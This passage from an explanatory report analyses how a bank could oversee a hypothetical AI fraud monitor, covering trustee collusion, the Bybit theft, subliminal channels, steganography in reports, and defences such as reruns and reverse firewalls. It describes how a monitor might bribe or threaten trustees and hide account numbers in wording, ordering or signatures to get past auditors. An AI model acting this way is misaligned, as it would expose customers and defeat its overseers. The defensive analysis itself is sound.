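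How the bank distributes models among the trustees matters too. Suppose trustees on the same model always agree with one another, and each model goes wrong independently with probability 0.1. If two trustees use one model, two use another and the fifth uses a third, a wrongful release needs at least two of the models to fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. If three trustees share a model, that model's failure alone is enough to release names, and the chance is back to 10%. Even 2.8% may be optimistic, since developers train on much of the same text, so their models may fail together.

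### When collusion pays

Economists have a standard model of the corrupt supervisor. Tirole argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, final version 1986) that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication.

In the model, a principal hires an agent whose output depends on the agent's effort and on how favourable the conditions are. The principal sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can pretend they are bad, work less and still collect the pay meant for hard work. The principal therefore also hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the true conditions. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it. If the proof would cost the agent money, the two can profit by hiding it and splitting what the agent keeps.

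At the bank, the board is the principal, the monitor is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. Suppose the auditor finds proof that a cheaper check on payments would have caught most of the missed frauds. The proof would spoil the monitor's request for customers' messages, so hiding it is worth some amount R to the monitor. Secret payments usually lose value on the way, because the parties have to disguise them. If each pound the monitor gives up is worth k pounds to the auditor, the auditor can gain at most kR by staying quiet. In a simplified version that ignores attitudes to risk, the board prevents collusion by offering a reward w for the proof, where

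w ≥ kR.

If R is £100,000 and k is 0.6, the reward has to be at least £60,000. If it were £40,000, the monitor could outbid the board by giving up about £67,000 and keep about £33,000. If one audit in five turns up such proof, a £60,000 reward costs the board an average of £12,000 per audit. The board can spend less by making secret payments harder, which lowers k, or by making its decisions depend less on any one report, which lowers R.

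Trustees are more expensive to corrupt than a lone auditor because the monitor needs three of them. If it divides R equally, each can gain at most £20,000, so a reward of that size for reporting an approach would be enough. The trustee would have to produce evidence, though, or the reward would encourage false reports.

Later work complicates the formula. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, the cost of arranging a corrupt deal varies with how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how risk-averse the supervisor is. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor not to investigate. An auditor who takes this deal has no proof of the missed frauds to hide. The bank can guard against this by requiring the auditor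 to log which cases the random draw selected and what each investigation found.

### What a monitor could offer

The monitor presumably has no money, but it could offer a key holder favours or information. It could leave a trustee's employer out of a report on banks with weak controls. If it recognised a trustee's own account in the payment data, it could score a suspicious transfer just below the alert threshold. Payments from ten million accounts also show which shops are losing customers, and a trader would pay well to know that before the shops announced their results. The monitor would need some form of secret signalling to pass on such a tip unnoticed.

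These offers are hypothetical, but they show a weakness in applying Tirole's model to an AI system. The monitor may give up almost nothing to do a favour worth thousands of pounds to a trustee, so k could be far above one. The reward needed to prevent collusion may then exceed anything the monitor itself stands to gain. If the monitor uses a threat instead and it works, the monitor gives up nothing at all.

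Corrupt deals are difficult in practice because neither side can take the other to court for breaking its promise. The bank's commitment to a fixed model may accidentally make them easier. If the committed model tends to treat cooperative trustees well, a trustee who has seen it do so can expect the same next month. The easiest precaution is to keep the monitor from learning which trustees approved which requests. It could still favour the trustees as a group, but it couldn't reward only the three who helped.

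Cryptography can also expose some key holders who sell their shares. Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021, and Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a more efficient version in 2024. The principle is visible in the bank's own scheme, where trustee i holds the value q(i) of a quadratic curve and the key is q(0). Suppose trustees 1 and 2 sell a program that contains their shares and works out the key once the buyer adds a third. If the buyer adds trustee 3's share, the program has to compute

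q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3).

An investigator who obtains the program can enter trustee 3's share, then enter it again with 1 added. The answer goes up by 1. It would have gone down by 2 if trustees 1 and 4 had made the program, and down by 8 if trustees 2 and 4 had made it. The size of the change identifies the sellers. The published schemes are more elaborate, partly because the evidence has to convince a court.

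Tracing works only when fewer than three trustees collude. Three corrupt trustees can calculate the key and sell it instead of their shares, and the key can't be traced to them because any three trustees would calculate the same number. Still, the risk of exposure should make it harder for a buyer to recruit trustees one at a time.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames the North Korean state. The money was in a wallet that required signatures from three of six people, according to Cyfrin's *Case study Bybit hack*, and three of them signed. Nobody had bribed the key holders or broken any encryption.

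*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the theft happened. The signers prepared transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The thieves broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and added code to the page.

1. It checked whether the user was from Bybit, and behaved normally for everyone else.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer meant to approve.
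3. It sent a different instruction to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. Once the signer had approved this, it put the original transfer back in place, with the new signature attached, for the next signer to see.

The substituted instruction was a "delegate call", which makes a wallet run an outside program as if it were the wallet's own code. The thieves' program overwrote the entry that specifies which code controls the wallet, which gave them control of it. All three signatures were genuine, so they passed the wallet's check.

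Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to Cyfrin, he said he had checked the web address and the destination on the page but "didn't check fully" the details on his separate signing device. The crucial difference was an operation code of 1 instead of 0 among long strings of letters and digits. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users would have found such details nearly impossible to detect. Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit had approved a similar-looking delegate call before, so even a signer who noticed the code might have thought it normal.

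The three signers were supposed to check one another, but they all relied on the same page. An investigation by the security firm Sygnia, quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. If all six signatures had been required, all six signers would probably have been deceived.

The bank's trustees would be just as vulnerable if the monitor, or anyone else who controlled their screens, could show them one case number while their devices signed for another. Like Bybit's signers, they would think they were approving a routine request, and routine requests get little attention.

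### Showing trustees what they sign

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. A small program on that computer calculates the hash of the intended transaction, and the signer compares it, character by character, with the hash on the signing device. This would catch a substituted transaction even if the main screen showed false details, provided that the second computer gets the intended details from a source other than the compromised page. But people who compare long codes every day will start to skip characters.

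Signers have less to do if the display is readable. The signing device translates the exact data it is about to sign into plain words, using instructions provided under the standard that Trail of Bits promotes. Rivas and colleagues also suggest giving the device less to translate. Bybit mostly needed to make simple transfers, and a wallet that could do nothing else would have had no delegate call to exploit. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might also have stopped the theft.

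The bank could do this for alerts fairly easily. A trustee's device needs to show little more than "Reveal the name in case 4417 to the fraud team". A program short enough for an auditor to read in full can produce that sentence. Its maker should have no connection with the monitor's developers.

Amendments to the mandate are much harder to display. A device can truthfully show that a trustee is about to approve a new model with a certain hash, but no short sentence can describe everything the new model will do, so the trustee depends on whoever tested it. Even a perfect display protects only against deception about the request itself. It would not protect the protest donor from a trustee who saw the case accurately but had already decided that the donor was dangerous.

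### The IACR's lost election

Splitting a key among several holders guards against collusion, but if every part is required, losing one makes decryption impossible. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios, a voting system that keeps individual votes encrypted, for its 2025 officer election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so the result could not be decrypted.

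The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (2025), a post to a cryptography mailing list. Nobody could recover the result, so the association cancelled the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December. For the rerun it announced clearer written procedures and a threshold of two out of three trustees (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). heise online's *Key gone* observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

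A scheme with n holders and a threshold of t can survive t − 1 dishonest holders and n − t lost shares. The IACR's original rule could survive two dishonest trustees but no losses, and the new one can survive one of each. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a share, the change cuts the risk of losing the result from about 3% to 0.03%. If each trustee also has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the risk that enough of them collude rises from 0.0001% to 0.03%. The new rule is clearly better on those numbers, but it looks less good if the trustees are friends who might become dishonest together.

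The bank's three-out-of-five rule tolerates two dishonest trustees or two lost shares. It also lets any three trustees block a release, and outsiders can't distinguish a lost share from one its holder is withholding. Suppose an auditor needs names to check whether the monitor has been flagging innocent people. Three trustees who sympathised with the monitor could claim to have lost their shares. The bank can make that excuse harder to use by having every trustee decrypt a test message each month, which would also reveal honest losses in time to issue new shares.

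### Trustees from rival institutions

One way to make trustees more independent is to choose them from organisations that distrust one another. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, whose scheme for unlocking phones relies partly on strangers' devices, also give keys to "custodians" such as courts, government agencies, civil rights watchdogs and universities. They assume that any custodian may be fully malicious and work with the police, but that at least one is honest. They want custodians with enough legal knowledge and money to examine a court order properly and resist pressure. They acknowledge that the scheme may be infeasible under a totalitarian government, where no institution is independent enough.

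Rivalry between trustees should be a good defence against bribery. A trustee from one bank has no use for a favourable report about a competing trustee's employer, and may even gain by exposing the deal. Rivalry protects less against deception, because rivals often buy the same software. Rivals may also agree for the same bad reason. In the week after a terrorist attack, for example, a court, a ministry and a university might all find an emergency request convincing.

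If only one holder is honest, a threshold scheme can stay safe against the others only if it requires every holder's share. Any holder can then block a release, or make one impossible by accident, as the IACR's trustee did. For the bank, five organisations with a threshold of three or four seems a better compromise, as long as no two of them share an owner, a software supplier or an AI model.

### Automatic trustees

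Another remedy is to give the key shares to simple programs, which can't be persuaded. Transparent decryption, a method intended to make secret decryption impossible, works this way. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a minimal version in which each trustee is a program that stores only a share of the decryption key, a signing key, and the latest root hash h it has seen from a public log. Anyone who wants to decrypt something must first enter a request R in the log. The trustee then receives R, the log's new root hash h′ and two short proofs.

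1. It checks the proof that R is in the log with root h′.
2. It checks the proof that this log extends the one with root h, so that nobody has removed or changed an earlier entry.
3. If both proofs are valid, it applies its key share, outputs the partial result and replaces h with h′. Otherwise it does nothing.

The trustee will also sign its current root hash together with a fresh number chosen by whoever asks. This lets people confirm that the trustee sees the same log they do, and that its answer is new rather than reused.

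Cheval and colleagues used a program called ProVerif to prove that if someone honestly encrypts a secret and somebody else later learns it, the first person will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can read the log and verify its proofs. Anyone who can't get a valid copy of the log should assume that somebody else has learned their secret. Earlier computer-checked proofs for systems of this kind treated the log as a plain list or a trusted database, while this one models the tree of hashes that real logs use.

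The result still assumes that the trustees behave correctly, but this threshold assumption now concerns software and the people who install it. Cheval and colleagues suggest that reputable charities and foundations, or dedicated security chips, could run the trustees. Five copies of one program would share any bug, much as five copies of an AI model share a weakness, although a program this small is far easier to check than a model. The bank could have a separate team write each program.

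No argument, favour or threat will move such a trustee, but it can't judge a request either. The minimal version doesn't check who is asking. If someone logged ten million requests, the trustee would help decrypt ten million names, and the public would find out from the log. The proposal allows authentication to be added, and the bank could add other formal conditions, such as a judge's signature, a day's delay and a limit of 150 names a week. These would prevent a mass release but wouldn't protect the protest donor, because a single signed request for that name would satisfy every condition.

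The bank could instead require both kinds of trustee, so that a release needs three people and the automatic trustees' check of the log. If one argument persuades all the people 10% of the time, they will still wrongly release names 10% of the time, but nobody can keep the request out of the log. Customers shouldn't see the entries immediately, since a real thief would read them too, so the bank would have to encrypt each entry for a fixed period and let the auditor read it in the meantime. The donor would learn of the release months later, when a complaint could get the trustees replaced but couldn't make the name secret again.

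## How permitted outputs can carry hidden information

If the monitor could hide the protest donor's account number in its weekly report, it could identify the donor to an accomplice without involving any of the trustees. The theory of such hidden messages began with a monitoring system meant to count nuclear missiles.

### The missile sensors

In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many American Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that each message needed a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Otherwise the Americans could have reported full silos as empty.

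Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that these signatures could carry hidden information. A Soviet sensor was supposed to report only whether its silo held a missile. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that if the sensor could also transmit its location, the Soviets could use that information to plan a first strike, and that one early design for the equipment had this weakness.

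A sensor could have revealed which of 1,000 silos it was in with only ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The first channels that Simmons found carried only a couple of bits per message, so this would have taken five messages. By 1998, he writes, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

The Americans could have read every message before forwarding it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how a sender can still hide one bit. The sender encrypts each message with a secret key, and the Americans decrypt it with a public key to check that it contains only the agreed information. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, e₁ and e₂, which turn the same message into two different ciphertexts. The public key decrypts both to the original message.

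The sender encrypts with e₁ to send a hidden 0 and with e₂ to send a hidden 1. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again with each key, and sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived. The Americans would find nothing hidden in the message itself, because the extra bit is in the choice between two ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message. Similarly, the bank's oversight board can approve every sentence of the weekly report and still not know why the monitor chose one wording over another.

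### Covert channels, steganography and subliminal channels

The term "covert channel" is older than Simmons's discovery. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the speed of the computer. The program can alternate between calculating and reading from a disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the pattern in the computer's performance. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code can transmit information reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

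Lampson put the bill for the service in a separate category, legitimate channels, because the owner has to receive it. The program can still encode data in the bill. Restricting the bill's form reduces the possible leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and Lampson thought that reducing it to zero would require more far-reaching measures. The monitor's weekly report is like the bill, since the monitor has to send the board something. The term "covert channel" can also be used more broadly for any path through a system that carries information it was not meant to carry, which includes data encoded in a bill or a report.

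Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer cannot tell it is there, whereas encryption conceals only a message's content. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), after leaks of cabinet documents in the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher apparently had word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words to trace disloyal ministers. Five bits would have been enough to tell 32 machines apart.

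A subliminal channel is a covert channel inside a cryptographic object, such as a digital signature, that still verifies correctly. If the bank's monitor sent information by varying how long it took to run, that would be a covert channel in Lampson's original sense. If it chose particular phrases in the weekly report to encode an account number, that would be steganography. If the software that signs the alerts hid the number in a signature, that would be a subliminal channel. Lobbying differs from all three because it works through content that the board can read.

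### Hiding a number in a signature

The ElGamal signature scheme shows how a valid signature can have room for a second message. The signer has a secret key x and publishes a large prime p, a base g and the value y = gˣ mod p. To sign a message M, the signer picks a random number k and calculates

r = gᵏ mod p,

s = (M − xr)/k mod (p − 1).

The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone can verify it by checking that gᴹ and yʳrˢ are equal modulo p.

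The same message has a great many valid signatures, one for each permitted value of k. A signer who wants to hide a number can therefore use it as k instead of picking k at random. A receiver who knows x can recover the number by rearranging the second equation:

k = (M − xr)/s mod (p − 1).

The signature looks normal to everyone else, provided the hidden number is unpredictable. Simmons calculates that signing a message this way triples its length. One third is the visible message, one third protects against forgery, and the last third can carry a hidden message of the same length.

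The receiver has to know the signer's secret key, and anyone with that key can forge the signer's signatures. Simmons's *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* describes this as a weakness of all the subliminal channels devised by then, and proposes a scheme in which the receiver learns less.

Another method requires no shared key. The signer tries different values of k until the last ten bits of r match the hidden message. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this would take about a thousand attempts, and each extra bit doubles the work. They suggest that a government could use such a channel to hide a few bits about a citizen's arrest record, HIV status or political reliability in the signature on an identity card.

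At the bank, the signing software would normally choose k, not the AI model, so this channel would mainly help whoever supplied that software. The model has more control over the wording of its reports.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

The two classical definitions of "undetectable" compare C(y), the probability that an ordinary monitor writes the report y, with S(y), the probability that a monitor hiding messages writes it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) traces one definition to Christian Cachin and the other to Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn.

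Cachin's definition measures the difference by relative entropy,

D(C‖S) = Σ C(y) log₂(C(y)/S(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible reports. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if D(C‖S) ≤ ε. It is perfectly secure if D(C‖S) = 0, which means that every report is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one. An auditor who sees only the reports then has no way to detect the messages, even with unlimited computing power.

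Suppose an ordinary monitor writes "rose" half the time and "increased" the other half. Another monitor could use "rose" for 0 and "increased" for 1. If it encrypted its message first, so that zeros and ones were equally common, it would use both words at the normal rate and the divergence would be zero. But if an ordinary monitor wrote "rose" 90% of the time, the same code would use "increased" five times as often as normal, and the divergence would be about 0.53 bits for each word chosen this way.

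Any auditor who never accuses an honest monitor must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), or 93% when ε = 0.1. If successive reports are independent, however, their divergences add up, so over 52 weekly reports the total could reach 5.2 and the guaranteed chance of escaping detection would fall to about 3%. Anderson and Petitcolas likewise note that an observer who sees more text can better estimate what is normal, so the rate at which a sender can safely hide information may fall, perhaps towards zero.

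Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define a method of hiding messages as secure if no efficient test can distinguish outputs with hidden messages from ordinary outputs noticeably better than guessing. Like the definition of secure multi-party computation, this standard allows statistical differences that would take too long to find in practice.

Anderson and Petitcolas describe a scheme by which ordinary prose might come close to this standard. The writer's word processor applies a hash function with a secret key to each finished sentence and gets a 0 or a 1. About half the time, the result isn't the next bit of the hidden message, so the computer beeps and the writer rephrases the sentence. To anyone without the key, the results look random. The writer can use any natural phrasing, so there is no list of code words for an auditor to find. But the rephrased sentences must be as natural as the ones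 they replace, or their style could expose the writer.

### How much a report can hide

The capacity of a hidden channel depends on how many acceptable outputs the sender has to choose from. If the monitor can send any of N reports, its choice can convey at most log₂ N bits, since a reader can't distinguish more messages than there are reports. If some reports are more common than others and the monitor has to keep to the normal frequencies, the limit is the entropy of the ordinary reports,

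H(C) = −Σ C(y) log₂ C(y),

which equals log₂ N when all N reports are equally likely and is lower otherwise.

Suppose the weekly report has six places where the monitor can choose among 16 equally good wordings. Each choice carries four bits, so the six together carry 24. That allows 16,777,216 combinations, enough to identify any of the bank's ten million accounts. If the wordings at each place are numbered from 0 to 15, the monitor could identify account 9,000,000 by using wordings 8, 9, 5, 4, 4 and 0. The board would see six unremarkable phrases, and the zero-knowledge proof would still verify.

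The capacity is smaller if the wordings are not equally common. If the usual phrase appears half the time at each place and the other 15 share the rest equally, each place has an entropy of just under three bits. Six places then carry about 18 bits, so the monitor would need two reports to identify one account.

The monitor can hide information in its choice of examples and the order of its alerts, as well as in its wording. If it picks five of last quarter's 40 missed frauds as examples, it has 658,008 possible selections, enough to carry another 19 bits. If it sends 100 alerts a week and can list them in any order, the order alone can carry about 525 bits, enough for 21 account numbers of 24 bits each. The same freedom that lets a monitor choose the most persuasive report also lets it encode information, although one choice may not serve both purposes well.

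Anderson and Petitcolas relate this limit to data compression. If two reports mean the same thing, a compression program that stored only meaning could keep one and discard the other. The space this would save, compared with compressing the exact text, is an upper limit on how much information the choice of version can hide. They stress that the sender may not be able to hide that much safely, because an observer might notice an unusual pattern well before the sender reached the limit.

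At 24 bits a week, the monitor could identify only 52 of the bank's ten million customers in a year. That is too few for mass surveillance, but it could seriously endanger a particular dissident or witness. The monitor could do wider harm by leaking a short, valuable secret. Anderson and colleagues note that narrow channels can leak cryptographic keys. A monitor with access to a 256-bit key could pass on the whole key in 11 reports.

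### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

The classical definitions require an auditor to know what ordinary outputs look like. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is circular for language models, because the auditor must already be able to recognize innocent text to collect a sample of it. Normal writing also varies between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not show what is normal for another.

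Auditors can instead ask another model whether a text looks suspicious, but a hidden message may look normal, and strange text may be a harmless by-product of training. For example, Anwar and colleagues note that some odd word choices in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model might or might not have been encoded reasoning.

Their alternative is to measure what readers can do with the text. People and AI systems generally hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should eventually make its receiver better at something. The definition compares the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. If Z is the text and U is a reader's best expected score on some task, the steganographic gap is

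Δ = [U_receiver(with Z) − U_receiver(without Z)] − [U_sentinel(with Z) − U_sentinel(without Z)].

A positive gap means that the receiver can use something in the text that the sentinel can't, or can't use as well. Only usable information counts, so a note in French gives nothing to a reader who knows only English, however much information it contains.

Suppose the bank's auditor suspects that an investigator is getting account numbers from the weekly report. The auditor asks the investigator and a sentinel to pick, from sets of four accounts, the one the monitor had secretly scored highest. Without the report, each is right 25% of the time. With it, the investigator's accuracy rises to 90%, a gain of 65 percentage points, and the sentinel's rises to 30%, a gain of 5. So 60 of the investigator's 65 points, or about 92% of what the investigator gained from the report, were unavailable to the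 sentinel.

This method can reveal a message even when Cachin's divergence is zero, because it doesn't depend on the text being unusual. In Anwar and colleagues' controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitoring model.

It requires the auditor to choose the right reader and the right task. If the hidden message concerned a shop's falling sales, a test about suspicious accounts might show no gap. An investigator who recognised the test could answer badly on purpose. The auditor sees only the score each reader actually gets, but the definition uses the best score that reader could achieve.

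A gap can also appear without any hidden information, because an experienced investigator might draw conclusions from openly stated facts that the sentinel would not. Subtracting each reader's score without the report corrects for what they already knew about the accounts, but not for their skill at interpreting reports. The more the two readers differ in that skill, the less reliable the comparison is.

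### Whether anyone can read the message

A hidden channel needs a receiver who knows how to read it, such as someone who knows the code the monitor uses to choose its phrases. In Simmons's schemes, the sender has to give the receiver some secret information in advance. This is a real obstacle for a monitor that starts to misbehave on its own after the bank has deployed it.

It is much less of an obstacle for a dishonest developer, who could train a code into the model before publishing the commitment and then read the weekly reports like anyone else. The missile sensors had a similar problem. According to an account on ScienceBlogs, the Soviets would have built the cryptographic module inside each sensor, so the people who designed the channel could also have received its messages. That account is second-hand, and a reader of the blog questioned its treaty details.

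The sender and receiver may not need to share a secret, either. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a form of steganography in which the sender encrypts a message with the receiver's public key, which anyone can use, and hides the result, which looks random. Anyone who knows the hiding method can extract the random-looking bits, but only the receiver has the private key needed to decrypt them. A monitor sending messages this way would still need to know the receiver's public key and use a hiding method that the receiver also knew.

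A second AI model might be a more likely receiver than a person, since the bank may use such a model as a filter, a trustee or a rival to the monitor. Two copies of one model might favour the same code without communicating. Anwar and colleagues describe only early signs of steganographic ability in current language models, but *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of frontier models can form a covert channel without agreeing on a convention beforehand.

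These experiments show that the ability exists, but not that any deployed monitor has used it. The bank's monitor would also need a reason to leak. It might have one if it were trying to win over a trustee with a tip about a failing shop, or if its developer had trained it to leak. An ordinary fraud detector would gain nothing by hiding account numbers in its reports.

A real weakness may be easy to fix once someone notices it. According to the ScienceBlogs account, the US National Security Agency accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would have been easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the missile-counting scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than to the flaw he found.

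## How far covert channels can be closed

A monitor can hide information only where it has a choice. Each remedy for covert channels therefore takes some choice away from the monitor or from the software around it.

How well a remedy works depends on where the leak comes from. If someone tampers with the process after the developers have committed to the model, for example by changing words in the report before it leaves the server, an auditor who can reproduce the model's output can detect the change. But if the developers trained a code into the model before committing to it, the report is what the committed model would produce, so reproducing it won't reveal the code. The bank can then only limit how much information the report could hide.

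### Leaving one valid output

ElGamal signatures can hide a number because the signer can choose among many valid signatures for the same message. The simplest hashed form of RSA, another signature scheme, leaves no such choice. The signer calculates s = H(M)ᵈ mod n from the message M, a secret number d and a public number n. Anyone can check that sᵉ mod n equals H(M), where e is also public, and only one value of s passes. The bank could close the channel in its alert signatures by switching to such a scheme. A supplier's promise that its ElGamal software derives the random number k from the message and the key would not be enough, because nobody without the key could check it.

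A report can also have a single valid version. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but a computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. The same seed should give the same choices. If the operator commits to the model, the records and the seed, only one report can have a valid proof of correct execution.

In practice, identical runs can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. An operator free to pick any of the 80 could hide about six bits. Special software can make the results identical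 if everyone uses the same type of chip. The bank could require a single type of chip more easily than a company that serves a chatbot from many kinds of machine.

### Randomness from someone else

A fixed seed gives little protection if the operator chooses it. The operator could try about a thousand seeds, find one whose report encodes any ten bits it likes, and commit to that seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes randomness that nobody on the server can choose, bias or redraw by restarting. The bank could have its auditor supply the seed after the operator has committed to the model and the week's records.

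The auditor can also help choose the random number in an ElGamal signature. The signer picks a number k₁ and sends the auditor R = g^(k₁) mod p, which fixes k₁ without revealing it. The auditor replies with a random k₂, and the signer has to use k = k₁k₂ mod (p − 1). Neither k₁ nor k₂ may share a factor with p − 1. The auditor can then check that the first half of the signature, r, equals R^(k₂) mod p. The auditor never learns k, and the signer can't make k carry a message because it had to fix k₁ before it knew k₂.

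In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt proposed systems that are provably free of subliminal channels and discussed their use in treaty verification and international bank communications.

### Proofs that fail on purpose

A signer who receives k₂ can compute the finished signature and then decide whether to send it. If the last bit of r doesn't suit its hidden message, the signer can submit a faulty proof or claim that the computer crashed. Whether the proof succeeds or fails conveys one bit. *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures* (Teşeleanu, 2021) follows Desmedt in calling this a fail-stop channel, and describes one in each of two later signing protocols.

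Single bits can add up to an account's identity. If the proof of the weekly report fails in six weeks of the year, those weeks can be chosen in 20,358,520 ways, more than enough to identify any of the bank's ten million accounts. Quiet retries are worse, because an operator who can restart with fresh randomness after each failure can keep failing until the signature ends in the bits they want.

The bank can't force a machine to finish a proof, but it can hide a failure to finish from outsiders. Two independent operators could hold the same committed model, encrypted records and seed. If one failed, the other would publish the same report at the usual time, and the auditor would investigate the failure in private. This doesn't work if both operators fail at the same time, and it puts the encrypted records in one more place.

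### Reverse firewalls

An independent machine can also replace the sender's randomness after a message is sent. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced such machines in 2015 as cryptographic reverse firewalls. A reverse firewall cleans a computer's outgoing messages in case the computer is compromised, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from harmful incoming messages.

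Suppose the bank's software encrypts an account holder's name m for the trustees with ElGamal encryption. The result is the pair

(gᵏ, m·yᵏ),

where y is the trustees' public key, k is a random number and all arithmetic is modulo p. The firewall picks its own random number j and multiplies the two halves by gʲ and yʲ, which gives

(gᵏ⁺ʲ, m·yᵏ⁺ʲ).

The trustees still recover m, but anything the software hid in its choice of k is lost. This works whether the software was tampered with or designed to leak from the start.

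The firewall can't read the name, so the bank doesn't have to trust it with secrets. A corrupt firewall could add hidden messages of its own, but the bank can guard against this by using two firewalls in a row, from different suppliers. If the first is honest, the second receives no hidden message to pass on. If the second is honest, it erases whatever the first added.

Re-randomising requires an exact rule for turning one ciphertext into another with the same meaning. English prose has no such rule, so a code hidden in the wording of the weekly report must be countered in some other way.

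### Rerunning the model

Rinberg and colleagues designed a defence against a thief who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary chatbot answers. The same method can detect other hidden content that someone adds on the server. It assumes a complete log, a separate verification server that the thief doesn't control, and no leaks through timing or other side channels.

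1. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. The verification server selects answers at random, so the thief can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It feeds each prompt and finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, which calculates a score for every possible token at every position in a single pass.
4. It uses the seed to regenerate the random noise that the original server should have added to those scores. The token with the highest total is the one an honest server should have chosen.
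5. It estimates how likely it is that rounding differences alone would have led an honest server to the token actually sent, and flags tokens for which this is too unlikely.

The server checks each token against the text that came before it in the logged answer, so one small difference doesn't affect the checks that follow. Processing a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating one. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of a closely related method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives.

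The likelihood estimates are imperfect. For the largest model that Rinberg and colleagues tested, about one honest token in 1,000 got the worst possible score, so they added another check. The system labels an unlikely token suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices before the noise was applied, and dangerous if not. In the main result the cut-off was the top eight, so a suspicious token could carry at most three bits. A token that passes can carry at most log₂ of the number of tokens that would have passed at that position.

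The researchers tested four open models on 500 real chatbot prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. Its plots measure the rate in percent, which makes the lower figure more plausible, but the text doesn't confirm it. At 1%, the verifier would wrongly flag about seven tokens in every honest 500-word report, which has about 700 tokens. At 0.01%, it would flag one token in about every 14 such reports.

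Slowing a covert channel 200-fold protects a model's weights much better than it protects a customer's data. A freely chosen token can carry about 16 bits, so at 0.5% of that rate, 700 tokens can carry 56 bits. A real attacker would probably not reach this upper limit, but an account number takes only 24 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues also derive a tighter limit for cases where the receiver doesn't know the seed and the server has no time to search through many versions. If 2% of tokens have two acceptable choices, as they estimate, a report can carry little more than

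0.02 × log₂ 2 × 700 = 14 bits,

so the operator would need two reports to identify the donor to the protest group. They suggest having the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave less choice. The bank can do better still by using identical chips and software that give exactly repeatable results. The auditor could then hold every report until a rerun matched it word for word, which would leave no room for changes to the wording.

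### When the approved model is the leak

Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme gives no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. The bank has the same problem if the developers trained the monitor to encode the donor's account number in its choice of phrases. A rerun would match every token, and the zero-knowledge proof would verify. Deterministic computation and a seed from the auditor wouldn't help, because a fixed program can still write different reports about different customers.

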